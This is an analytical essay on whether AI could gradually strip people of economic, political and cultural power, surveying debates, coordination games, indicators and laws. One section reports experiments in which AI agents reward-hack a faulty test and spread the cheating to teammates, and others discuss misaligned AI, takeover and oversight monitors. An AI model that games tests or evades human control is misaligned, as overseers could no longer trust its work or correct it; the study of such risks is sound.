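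AI could reduce a state's need for its people more than oil does. Oil runs out, which gives a sensible ruler a reason to develop other industries, whereas AI keeps improving. More importantly, an oil state still needs engineers to run the wells, officials to pay salaries and soldiers to guard the palace. The ruler has to keep at least these people loyal, because any of them can strike, leak information or join a coup. Advanced AI and robots could eventually do their jobs too, so people could end up worse off than in even the worst oil state.

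But the oil record suggests that a windfall helps existing dictators more than it destroys existing democracies, and many of the countries that will earn the most from AI are democracies. Oil states can also sell to customers abroad, whereas if machines did nearly all the work worldwide, foreign workers would have no wages to spend. Drago and Laine reply that companies, governments and very rich people could trade among themselves. They expect the curse unless people prevent it. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, calls a similar breakdown of democratic institutions a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very harmful outcome.

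### Kings who kept their crowns

Oil shows how rulers might stop needing the public, but not how rulers themselves could lose power. For that, Duvenaud points to kings who became figureheads. He also cites English landowners, who had land and political connections when the Industrial Revolution began and could see it happening, but mostly failed to share in the new wealth. He fears that people could likewise remain the legal owners of an economy they neither run nor understand.

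The obvious objection is that kings were forced to give up power. Charles I of England tried to rule without Parliament, lost a civil war and was executed in 1649. James II fled in 1688 after a Dutch army landed and his officers deserted him. French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI in 1793, which gave other monarchs a strong reason to compromise. If AI systems had to take power from people by force, that would be a violent takeover, not gradual disempowerment.

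Yet much of the British crown's power did disappear without a fight. Queen Anne was the last monarch to veto a bill passed by Parliament, in 1708. In 1834 William IV dismissed his government and appointed ministers he preferred. They could not win a majority in the election that followed, and within months he had to take the old government back. He still had the legal right to choose ministers, but he could no longer use it successfully because a government now needed Parliament's support more than the king's. Nobody had to repeat the violence of the 17th century, though it had shown what could happen to a king who resisted.

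The aristocrats are a weaker example. Many owned coal mines or land under growing cities and profited from industry. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners still made up more than half of Britain's very richest people until about 1880, a century after industrialisation began. Cheap American grain then reduced the income from farmland. Owners of something scarce can therefore stay rich for a long time, although people with shares in the wrong companies might not.

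Unlike AI systems that did what their owners wanted, the members of Parliament who took power from Charles I also had interests of their own and could raise an army. He summoned them in 1640 because he needed money for a war, and they used that need to demand power for themselves. Obedient AI systems would make no such demands, however much their owners needed them. For people to become figureheads in the same way, the systems would have to develop aims of their own, or institutions would have to reward managers for ignoring the owners. Duvenaud admits that he has no conclusive argument that people would lose their share of the wealth, and thinks they might keep a small part of it indefinitely.

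## What do critics say would keep people in power?

Many people who worry about AI still doubt that humanity will lose power gradually. Some think this could happen only if AI systems pursued goals of their own, or if a few humans used obedient systems to take control. Others think the public would notice and fight back.

### Owners, advisers and leaders

Tom Davidson, who has also studied how AI could help a small group stage a coup, argues in detail that aligned AI would leave at least some people in charge. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that people may stop earning wages and that states may then neglect most of their citizens, but he regards this as power passing to a few humans. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

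Davidson expects owners to receive the income that workers lose. Those owners would not need to understand the new economy, because AI advisers could invest the money for them.

He doubts that AI systems would grow rich even if the law let them keep their wages. Suppose an AI accountant earned $3 an hour and cost $1 an hour to run. Companies would run more copies until competition pushed the wage close to $1, and the accountants would have almost nothing left to save. A commenter objected that companies face competition too, yet some earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and gain a lasting advantage.

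Davidson suggests that the state could help people who own nothing by taxing AI, giving every citizen a sum of money, and requiring them to invest it and spend only the returns. Their income would then no longer depend on the state's annual budget.

Machines may come to produce most films, songs and political arguments, but Davidson expects people to keep control of culture by choosing what to pay for. He also expects people to learn from seeing others get hooked on harmful content and do badly. Kulveit replied in the comments that culture shapes what people want. He pointed to anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan that influence right-wing debate in the United States, though their owners have almost no economic power. Davidson answered that humans will own the machines that make culture. That may not help much, since people already publish clickbait for money, and a company competing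 for attention would have its AI do the same.

Another commenter gave a better reason for optimism. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, even though he was hostile to it, because very few writers were as witty. If AI makes wit easy to produce, 1% of the world's content-making machines might produce work in favour of human control that is as entertaining as what the other 99% produce against it. People could then choose whichever they found more appealing.

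Davidson finds it hardest to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would lose power. Truthful advisers would warn them, and they would have reason to keep their bargains because the same few people would deal with one another repeatedly. He suggests that, at worst, a leader could wait in a bunker while loyal machines competed, and later control whatever they had won.

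He also does not think handing over decisions is bad in itself. People are often selfish and closed-minded, and he thinks it could be a grave mistake to withhold control from an aligned machine that was wiser and better motivated.

### Whom the machines would serve

Kulveit replies that a machine can obey an institution without obeying anyone in it. If the American government's AI served the state as a whole, he argues, officials would end up approving whatever it proposed. If it served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, and citizens and the rest of the state would fight this.

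For example, a housing office's program might follow the law, the budget and the procedures that past directors approved. Each of these would hinder a new director who wanted to help more families. The office's other staff couldn't change the program either. The program would do what the office required, although no one there directed it any more.

Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the program's goals, and why a machine that really served the state would neglect the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. Kulveit thinks this overestimates leaders' freedom, because the person at the top of a large organisation often has to do what the organisation requires. A chief executive who gives up profits to treat customers kindly may well lose the job. But the shareholders who would dismiss the chief executive are people too. To show that everyone could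 lose power, Kulveit needs an example of an institution whose demands people could not change even if they acted together.

Duvenaud doubts that ordinary people will have loyal advisers. He told 80,000 Hours that such advisers are the biggest reason for hope, but that governments may not allow them. He thinks a government is unlikely to let everyone have an AI that could organise an effective protest or a coup against it. It might instead keep fully obedient systems for itself and give the public restricted versions. Davidson's advisers would then protect leaders but not citizens, and power would become concentrated, as Davidson fears.

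Duvenaud also thinks that a gradual loss of power would probably lead to a sudden one. If someone goes on the radio today and claims to be the new president, people can call soldiers they know to find out whether it is true. Once robots have replaced the soldiers, nobody can easily check who is in charge. People who mainly fear a coup therefore have a reason to resist gradual disempowerment, even if they think it would never be complete.

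### Ownership without leverage

The owners Davidson describes need somebody to enforce their ownership. Kulveit points out that property rights feel secure in countries like Britain because the state upholds them, so people who live on investments rely heavily on the state. Davidson asked why they would rely on it more than owners do today. Someone replied in the comments that a worker who loses all her savings can still live on her wages, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

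Owning shares in the right companies may also be difficult. The same reply noted that most people in the United States and Canada then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. This was largely a side effect of rules meant to protect small investors and of companies' reluctance to sell shares to the public. But another commenter observed that such rules would keep out most AI systems too. The rules help to explain how wealth could concentrate among a few investors, but not how it could pass from people to machines.

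*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a mathematical model of when property rights hold. In the model, they protect people only while the sum of what AI gains from people's cooperation and what it would lose in a conflict is greater than the share of resources people need. Suppose, in invented units, that people need 10, AI gains 7 from their cooperation, and it would lose 5 in a conflict. The total of 12 is more than 10, so AI does better by respecting people's property. If AI stops needing people, the total falls to 5, and it does better by taking what they own.

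The model supports Kulveit's worry about ownership, but it concerns AI that neither needs people nor cares about them, so it does not support his claim that obedient AI could disempower everyone. A government that no longer needed most of its citizens might make the same calculation about their land and shares, but the people running it would keep their own.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, is more hopeful. It argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could share the gains through tax credits or a basic income. Most people's position would then depend on whether the government still answered to its voters, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that accountability to weaken.

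### Does staying in control cost too much?

David Krueger, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, puts more weight on competition. He expects a company that tells its AI to make the company as powerful as possible to beat a rival that gives the same order but adds that its human managers must stay in charge. By the time the first company wins, he expects its managers to have lost control.

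Whether he is right depends on how long the restriction continues to use up the cautious company's resources. Suppose the two companies start equal, and the cautious one uses a tenth of its resources once to make sure that its AI is loyal. If both then grow at the same rate, it keeps about 47% of their combined resources. But if it instead has to supervise its AI permanently, and so grows 25% a year while the other grows 30%, its share falls from half to 31% after 20 years and 12% after 50.

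Davidson expects alignment to take something like a one-time effort, because once AI systems are fairly well aligned, millions of them could work on alignment research and improve it quickly. Owners could then let an aligned system compete without supervision and decide later how to spend what it earned. Krueger expects severe trade-offs between safety and performance to last. A developer may know how to build a safe system and still choose a riskier one that performs better, because its rivals will do the same.

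He also thinks leaders might knowingly give up power. A ruler could accept a hundred years of wealth and influence in exchange for letting a machine act freely afterwards. Each ruler who took such a deal would gain a short-term advantage, making it harder for the others to refuse.

Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the argument himself, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his story, about twenty leading AI companies and several blocs of countries compete, and customers prefer AI that flatters them. The machines don't seek power, but they use more than 99% of what they produce on things that are worthless to people. Those who warn about this seem to be attacking everyone else's politics, so most people ignore them.

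The machines in that story are misaligned, so Davidson also considers a version in which alignment is solved. Companies know how to build truthful AI but don't sell it, because customers dislike hard truths. Eventually even the companies' managers have no honest AI to advise them. Davidson finds this scenario coherent but not very likely, for two reasons. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, which may make it truthful elsewhere too, and a company's staff would have strong reasons to want honest systems for themselves.

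Even if misalignment is the main danger, people's economic position could determine how much harm it does. A commenter on Davidson's essay pointed out that if the economy still needed people, even fairly serious misalignment might not end in catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment would remove this margin of safety.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies and governments would run thousands of AI systems that read and build on one another's work, but much of this argument treats alignment as a property of a single system. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether a group of systems can misbehave when its members rarely do so alone. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

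The 17 experiments involved about 20,000 AI agents, programs that can carry out a task by themselves. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code accepted only a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An agent could submit correct code and fail, stop and report the fault, or cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer.

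When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's previous submissions. When the record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheating, 94% of the agents who saw this cheated, compared with 4% when the record showed only honest work.

Catching cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked well only if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that the system had not labelled, but 82% copied one that it had already accepted.

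Cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. In the networks without warnings, 30% of agents were cheating by the final round. Overall, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

This is good evidence that testing agents one at a time can miss a failure of the group. But all the tasks were the same kind, most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. In teams that started with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the agents' instructions, saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none cheated.

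The experiments support Kulveit's argument less than they may seem to, because the agents were not obedient machines that disempowered people. They broke an explicit rule, so they were misaligned in a way that tests on single agents had mostly missed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat, which suggests that some models can resist such pressure, as Davidson would hope. But a government that bought thousands of agents because each had passed its tests might still find that they cut corners when working together.

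### Would people notice and resist?

Davidson thinks a slow loss of power would be easier to stop than a coup, which may be over before anyone can respond. People would understand the problem better as it developed, and the more they stood to lose, the harder they would try to solve it.

Jedlička argues that merely expecting trouble can change what happens. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail and withdraw their money, it does fail, even if its finances were sound. A prediction can also defeat itself. If enough people believe that AI is about to transform the world, they may organise to slow, regulate or stop it. Jedlička calls such a turning point a "social singularity". It could come before the technology that people fear, and might prevent it.

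Jedlička complains that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. Feedback can also counteract a change, as when a thermostat switches the heating off because the room has warmed up. In politics, lost jobs and lost choices could lead people to form unions, parties and protest movements. Psychologists have also found that people who feel someone is threatening their freedom often try to restore it.

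Jedlička expects conflict between AI's supporters and opponents, because people who work for AI companies or grow attached to AI companions might defend the technology. Jedlička cites Nozawa and others (2026), who found that children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak.

American voters already show some of this resistance. On 3 November 2026, they voted against data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers, in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

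Concern about AI goes well beyond those towns. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% said AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll from September in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

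Jedlička therefore seems right that it is unrealistic to assume society would hardly react. But the opponents of data centres cite utility bills, water use and air pollution. A company that paid for its own power and used little water might win them over without giving them any more influence over AI. A town can also block a data centre while its council keeps automating housing claims on computers elsewhere. The votes show that people will organise against a visible local nuisance, but a gradual loss of influence may be neither visible nor local.

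Resistance can also fail. Jedlička accepts that a government that suppresses an uprising may become stronger, and that people could still lose control of AI permanently. Societies have recovered from earlier upheavals, but this is weak reassurance because none of them faced machines that might be more intelligent than people.

### The problem is always somebody else's

In reply to people who trust society to correct itself, Kulveit says that critics often accept the danger in one system and expect another to deal with it. He finds this especially common among specialists, who understand their own system well but take for granted that the others will keep working.

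He compares this to a shell game, the street trick in which the pea is always under another shell. Suppose the economy, the state and culture each have a 20% chance of failing people. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If one cause, such as people no longer being needed, makes them fail together, the chance could be as high as 20%.

But the reply only shows that people should not count the same safeguard several times, not that all the safeguards will fail. One safeguard can reasonably rely on another as long as the other works. Kulveit's critics would answer him best by naming one institution that could protect people even while the others were getting worse, and explaining what would keep it working. Elections are an obvious candidate because people can vote without being rich or having jobs, though officials would still have to carry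 out the result.

### Ten states that all lose

The people of one state may see the danger clearly and keep control of their government, yet still be unable to stop the process alone. Suppose ten states each decide whether to hand most of their government to machines. A state that delegates gains 5, because its administration becomes cheaper and its army faster. But it also reduces every state's payoff by 1, including its own, for example because the others have to arm against it and its machines make the world harder for people to influence.

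A state that delegates therefore gains 5 and loses 1 through its own decision, so it always ends up 4 better off than if it had refused:

| Other states that delegate | Result if this state delegates | Result if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 |
| Four | 0 | −4 |
| All nine | −5 | −9 |

If every government reasons like this, all ten delegate. Each gains 5 and loses 10, so each ends at −5. If they had all refused, each would have ended at 0. This can happen even when every government is well informed, and a truthful AI adviser that was asked only what was best for one country would recommend delegating.

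An enforceable penalty above 4 for delegating makes refusing the better choice. With a penalty of 5, a state that delegates ends up 1 worse off than if it had refused, whatever the others do. All ten states then refuse, so none is penalized.

An agreement could help even if some states stayed out. If six states refuse to delegate and four delegate, the six each end at −4, slightly better than the −5 they would get if everyone delegated. The four outsiders each get 1, which the six may find hard to accept. With only five members, each member would end at −5, no better than if everyone delegated.

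Davidson suggests that repeated dealings could replace a formal penalty. Suppose a state that breaks the agreement gains 4 in the first year, after which the others abandon it too and every state loses 5 a year. Cheating then benefits the state only if its leaders value each year at less than about 44% of the year before. If the state could hide its cheating for five years, cheating would benefit it if its leaders valued each year at less than about 85% of the one before. Many more governments fit that description, especially those facing an election or a war.

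### Could anyone enforce the penalty?

Governments have made penalties like this work. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade in chemicals that damage the ozone layer with countries that had not joined. This made staying out expensive, and eventually every country joined. But industry found substitutes for most of the chemicals, so governments gave up little by complying. If AI brings large military and economic advantages, they would give up much more by complying with limits on it.

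Delegation would also be harder to detect. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but they can't easily tell whether the officials in a ministry make decisions or just approve a machine's proposals. If a state gains 4 by cheating and has a one in four chance of getting caught, a penalty of 5 won't deter it, because the expected penalty is only 1.25. The penalty would have to be above 16. Relying on promises would be dangerous. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no system of inspections, and then secretly built up a huge weapons programme.

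AI might help to check whether countries comply with an agreement. But according to Davidson, one country's AI can't confirm that another's will keep the agreement without inspecting its code and training data. The other country will refuse, because the inspecting AI might pass on its secrets. That country would first have to inspect the other's AI, and the other would refuse for the same reason. Countries could perhaps solve this by building a system together, but they would have to trust one another enough to start.

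Even states that could verify an agreement might fail to reach one. Krueger points out that there is no obviously correct way to divide the gains from cooperation. In the example all ten states are alike, but a country that expected to lead the world in AI might gain 12 from delegating instead of 5. Its rivals would then have to set a penalty above 11 or pay it not to delegate. States might also disagree about which kinds of delegation to forbid, since a ban that included automatic family allowances would make people worse off for no good reason.

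Davidson is more optimistic because few countries and companies lead in AI. There could be two states instead of ten, and two governments can watch each other more closely than ten can. Duvenaud answers that people have often seen a disaster coming and failed to prevent it. Before a world war, for example, each country's efforts to protect itself can make the war more likely.

He compares humanity to monkeys in a forest next to a growing city. A single city government could decide to protect the forest. Without one, each new neighbour has a reason to take a little more land, and nobody can guarantee that this will stop.

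Duvenaud therefore thinks the only stable good outcomes involve strong global coordination. He finds this frightening too, because a world authority that got things wrong could lock everyone into its mistake. He expects advanced AI to make binding agreements easier, perhaps through a shared system that every side could inspect. But people may lose influence before such an agreement is possible, so they may have little say in what it contains.

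## Is human influence already shrinking?

If people need influence to reach an agreement about AI, it matters how much they have already lost. How often they use AI doesn't measure this, because two offices can use it equally while only one has lost control. For example, programs might draft nine out of ten decision letters in each of two housing offices. In the first, officials rewrite 15 of every 100 drafts, and when the council raises the benefit, the letters change within a week. In the second, officials sign every draft unchanged, and nobody knows how to put the council's new rule into the program.

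The best evidence of lost influence would be cases where people wanted a different outcome, tried to get it, and failed because machines had taken over the work. Such cases are hard to observe, so researchers mostly look for changes that would probably accompany them.

### What to measure

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each societal system. In the economy, they would track labour's share of income and, separately, AI's share, along with the number of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. In culture, they would measure how much popular content people still create, and how common and how deep relationships with AI have become. Their political indicators include the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in policy, law and security, and whether democratic procedures still change outcomes.

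Each of these could move for reasons that have little to do with influence:

| Indicator | What a change might mean | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income falls | The economy needs people less | Trade or monopoly can have the same effect |
| AI makes more popular content | People shape culture less | People may still choose what the AI makes and what they watch |
| Laws become more complex | Citizens need machines to understand them | Lawmakers wrote complicated laws long before AI |
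| AI drafts more policy | Officials decide less | Officials may use the time they save to think harder |

Kulveit and colleagues describe telling AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence as an open research problem. They also point out that many of these systems have no outside standard for how well they serve people now.

### Wages and jobs

According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour's share of American income stayed at around 60% for over a century. The official series for American non-farm businesses looks less stable. It fell by several percentage points between 2000 and the early 2010s, and in 2025 it reached about 54%, its lowest level since it began in 1947. Gradual disempowerment would produce a fall like this, but most of the fall happened before AI chatbots became available. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth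 of very profitable companies with few employees.

Employment had not fallen in the same way. In 2025 about 80% of Americans aged 25 to 54 had a job, close to the highest share since 2001. This share is a better guide than the unemployment rate, which leaves out people who have stopped looking for work.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a study of payroll records by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies may explain part of the decline.

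### Who leads research at the AI companies

AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own systems, and some now publish figures on how much work they delegate. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The estimate uses an Epoch AI scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI works without any person). AI "leads" at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work but was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

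Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic based the estimate on Slack messages and other internal records. According to the article, Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such estimates and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report, estimates how often the company's agents succeed without human help at tasks that researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

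Some of the improvement may have come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, a caveat that Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) repeats from the company. If researchers delegated only those two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from a tenth of the tasks to half, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 52% without the agents getting better at either.

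The figures also don't show who chooses the goals. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), estimated that in mid-August agents did 3.1 days of work for every day of human work. But very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and decided whether to release a system. More than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once.

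People may also be starting to share the choice of ideas with AI systems. According to Infobae, the researchers responsible for the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

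Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 programming sessions, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement about the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A company could respond by letting Claude choose more of the steps, or by leaving the choice to people and giving them Claude's improved advice.

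METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research. It found that human researchers remained in control and that AI helped mainly as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It also found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers.

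Anthropic's figures on supervision may be better evidence about human influence than the 26% figure. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed transcripts afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week, of which about 50 went to a person. Business Today reports that this system flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000, which implies a total of 50 million to 100 million a week. People therefore see about one transcript in every one to two million through this channel. That may be enough if the automatic checks are good, but people still depend on software to select the transcripts they review.

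### What happens in conversations with Claude

People can also lose influence over their own lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic when they wrote the paper, and the other two, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

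They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Suppose a resident is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might wrongly convince the resident that the forest is worthless scrub, pressure them into ranking economic needs above nature, or draft a letter to the council that misstates their view.

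A transcript seldom reveals what someone really values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm. They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written.

| Kind of distortion | What counts as severe potential | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
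| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

Severe cases were rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to do so, as did about 5% of those on society and culture or on health. In software development, which made up around 40% of use, the rate was below 1%.

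In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's words in ways that didn't fit their values, often because the users regretted what they had done. A company that trained its model only to please users could therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training and found that it neither clearly encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers.

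Among the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025 but staying below 10%. New Claude models came out around then, but the mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. The rise also appeared within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot fully explain it.

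An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, classified the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings came within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so a rating within that margin could still call a moderate case severe. Sharma and colleagues also saw each conversation in isolation, so they probably missed people who later regretted a decision and never told Claude. Friends and newspapers confirm false beliefs too, and without a comparison with human advisers, the study cannot show whether Claude does so more often.

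Delegation is far more common than these harms. More than half of the roughly 250,000 Claude conversations in one study involved people delegating consequential tasks, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). Sharma and colleagues would not call such delegation disempowering if people understood their situation and got results that fitted their values. Their definition could therefore miss the loss of power in a city whose residents were all well informed and content but could no longer change its housing policy.

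They suggest that the individual problem could become a social one because people who work with AI may outcompete people who work without it, even if the work they produce reflects their values less well. Economically and culturally important work could then drift away from what people value, even though people would still be doing it.

### Losing the skill to check

Losing a skill does not always mean losing influence. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a traveller who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. The loss matters when people need the skill to notice a machine's mistake or to take the work back.

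The best-known evidence from real work concerns Polish doctors who look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four clinics introduced an AI system that highlights suspicious tissue. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the system was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were experienced, and the change took only months. But the study did not assign patients at random, so differences between the two groups or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall.

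Randomised experiments have found that AI can also hinder people from learning a skill. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar set of software tools, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant were not significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the others. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who had it write the code.

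The assistant's design also matters. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that access to an ordinary chatbot raised marks in practice sessions by 48%. But when those students later took an exam without the chatbot, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

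None of these studies followed people for years or tested political judgement. AI can leave people with either the easier or the harder parts of a job. Anthropic estimated in January 2026 that if Claude took over the tasks people already use it for, travel agents would lose complex planning and keep routine ticket sales, while property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep negotiation. The estimate covers the content of jobs and doesn't measure anyone's ability.

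### Parliaments, ministries and the length of the law

Sharma and colleagues mention that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to write speeches. In September 2025 the MP Tom Tugendhat mocked colleagues for opening with "I rise to speak", an American phrase that he blamed on ChatGPT. Counting such phrases can help roughly estimate how many speeches AI drafted, but it can't show whether AI changed anyone's position. Politicians also relied on human speechwriters long before AI.

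Measurements of AI use in the civil service have mostly concerned efficiency. In late 2024 the British government gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 officials, who estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. To measure influence, the government would also have had to record how often officials rejected the assistant's drafts and whether its use changed ministers' decisions.

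Laws have become more complex, but this began too early for AI to be the cause. The legal scholar Daniel Martin Katz and colleagues found that federal laws in the United States and Germany became much longer and more interconnected between 1994 and 2018. Growth after 2023 would be evidence that AI contributed only if it were clearly faster than the earlier trend.

The most direct political indicator is whether the public still gets what it wants. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared Americans' opinions on 1,779 policy questions between 1981 and 2002 with what the government then did. After accounting for the preferences of the rich and of interest groups, they found that average citizens seemed to have almost no independent influence. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine in ten of the questions, so average citizens often got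 their way anyway. Researchers could repeat this comparison as governments delegate more to machines, but average citizens may have had little influence to begin with.

### What has moved so far

The clearest change is that AI companies have delegated much more of their research to AI within a few months, although people still make most decisions about the research's goals. Labour's share of income has fallen and law has become more complex, but both trends began too early to be good evidence about AI. Employment among Americans of prime working age had not fallen by 2025. Studies of skill show losses in particular tasks. The rise in potentially disempowering conversations with AI has several possible explanations.

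Some of the most useful indicators seem to have no regular statistics. National accounts do not separate AI's income from other returns to capital, and no statistical office appears to count the major corporate decisions that AI makes or the money it spends unsupervised. Governments more readily publish lists of the AI systems they use than records of how often officials overrule those systems. A housing office could start by recording how many drafts its staff change, how long a new council rule takes to reach tenants, and whether the office could process claims for a week with the program switched off.

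## Which laws and institutions could keep people in charge?

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They and others have proposed many partial remedies, from a legal right to a human decision to a limit on how intelligent AI may become. A remedy has to work where it is adopted and also survive competition from governments and companies that do without it, because people tend to abandon a rule that keeps them falling behind.

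### The right to a human decision

The best-known law of this kind is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the last exception, a parliament could let a housing office decide claims by machine, with those safeguards.

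The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an office can have an official click "approve" on every decision. Courts have made this loophole harder to use. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's human review was little more than symbolic when the company dismissed drivers its software had flagged for fraud.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A woman whose loan application had failed wanted to know how SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. If the court had agreed, the woman would have had nobody to ask, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. By the same reasoning, a program's rating of a housing claim might count as an automated decision even if an official signs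 every letter.

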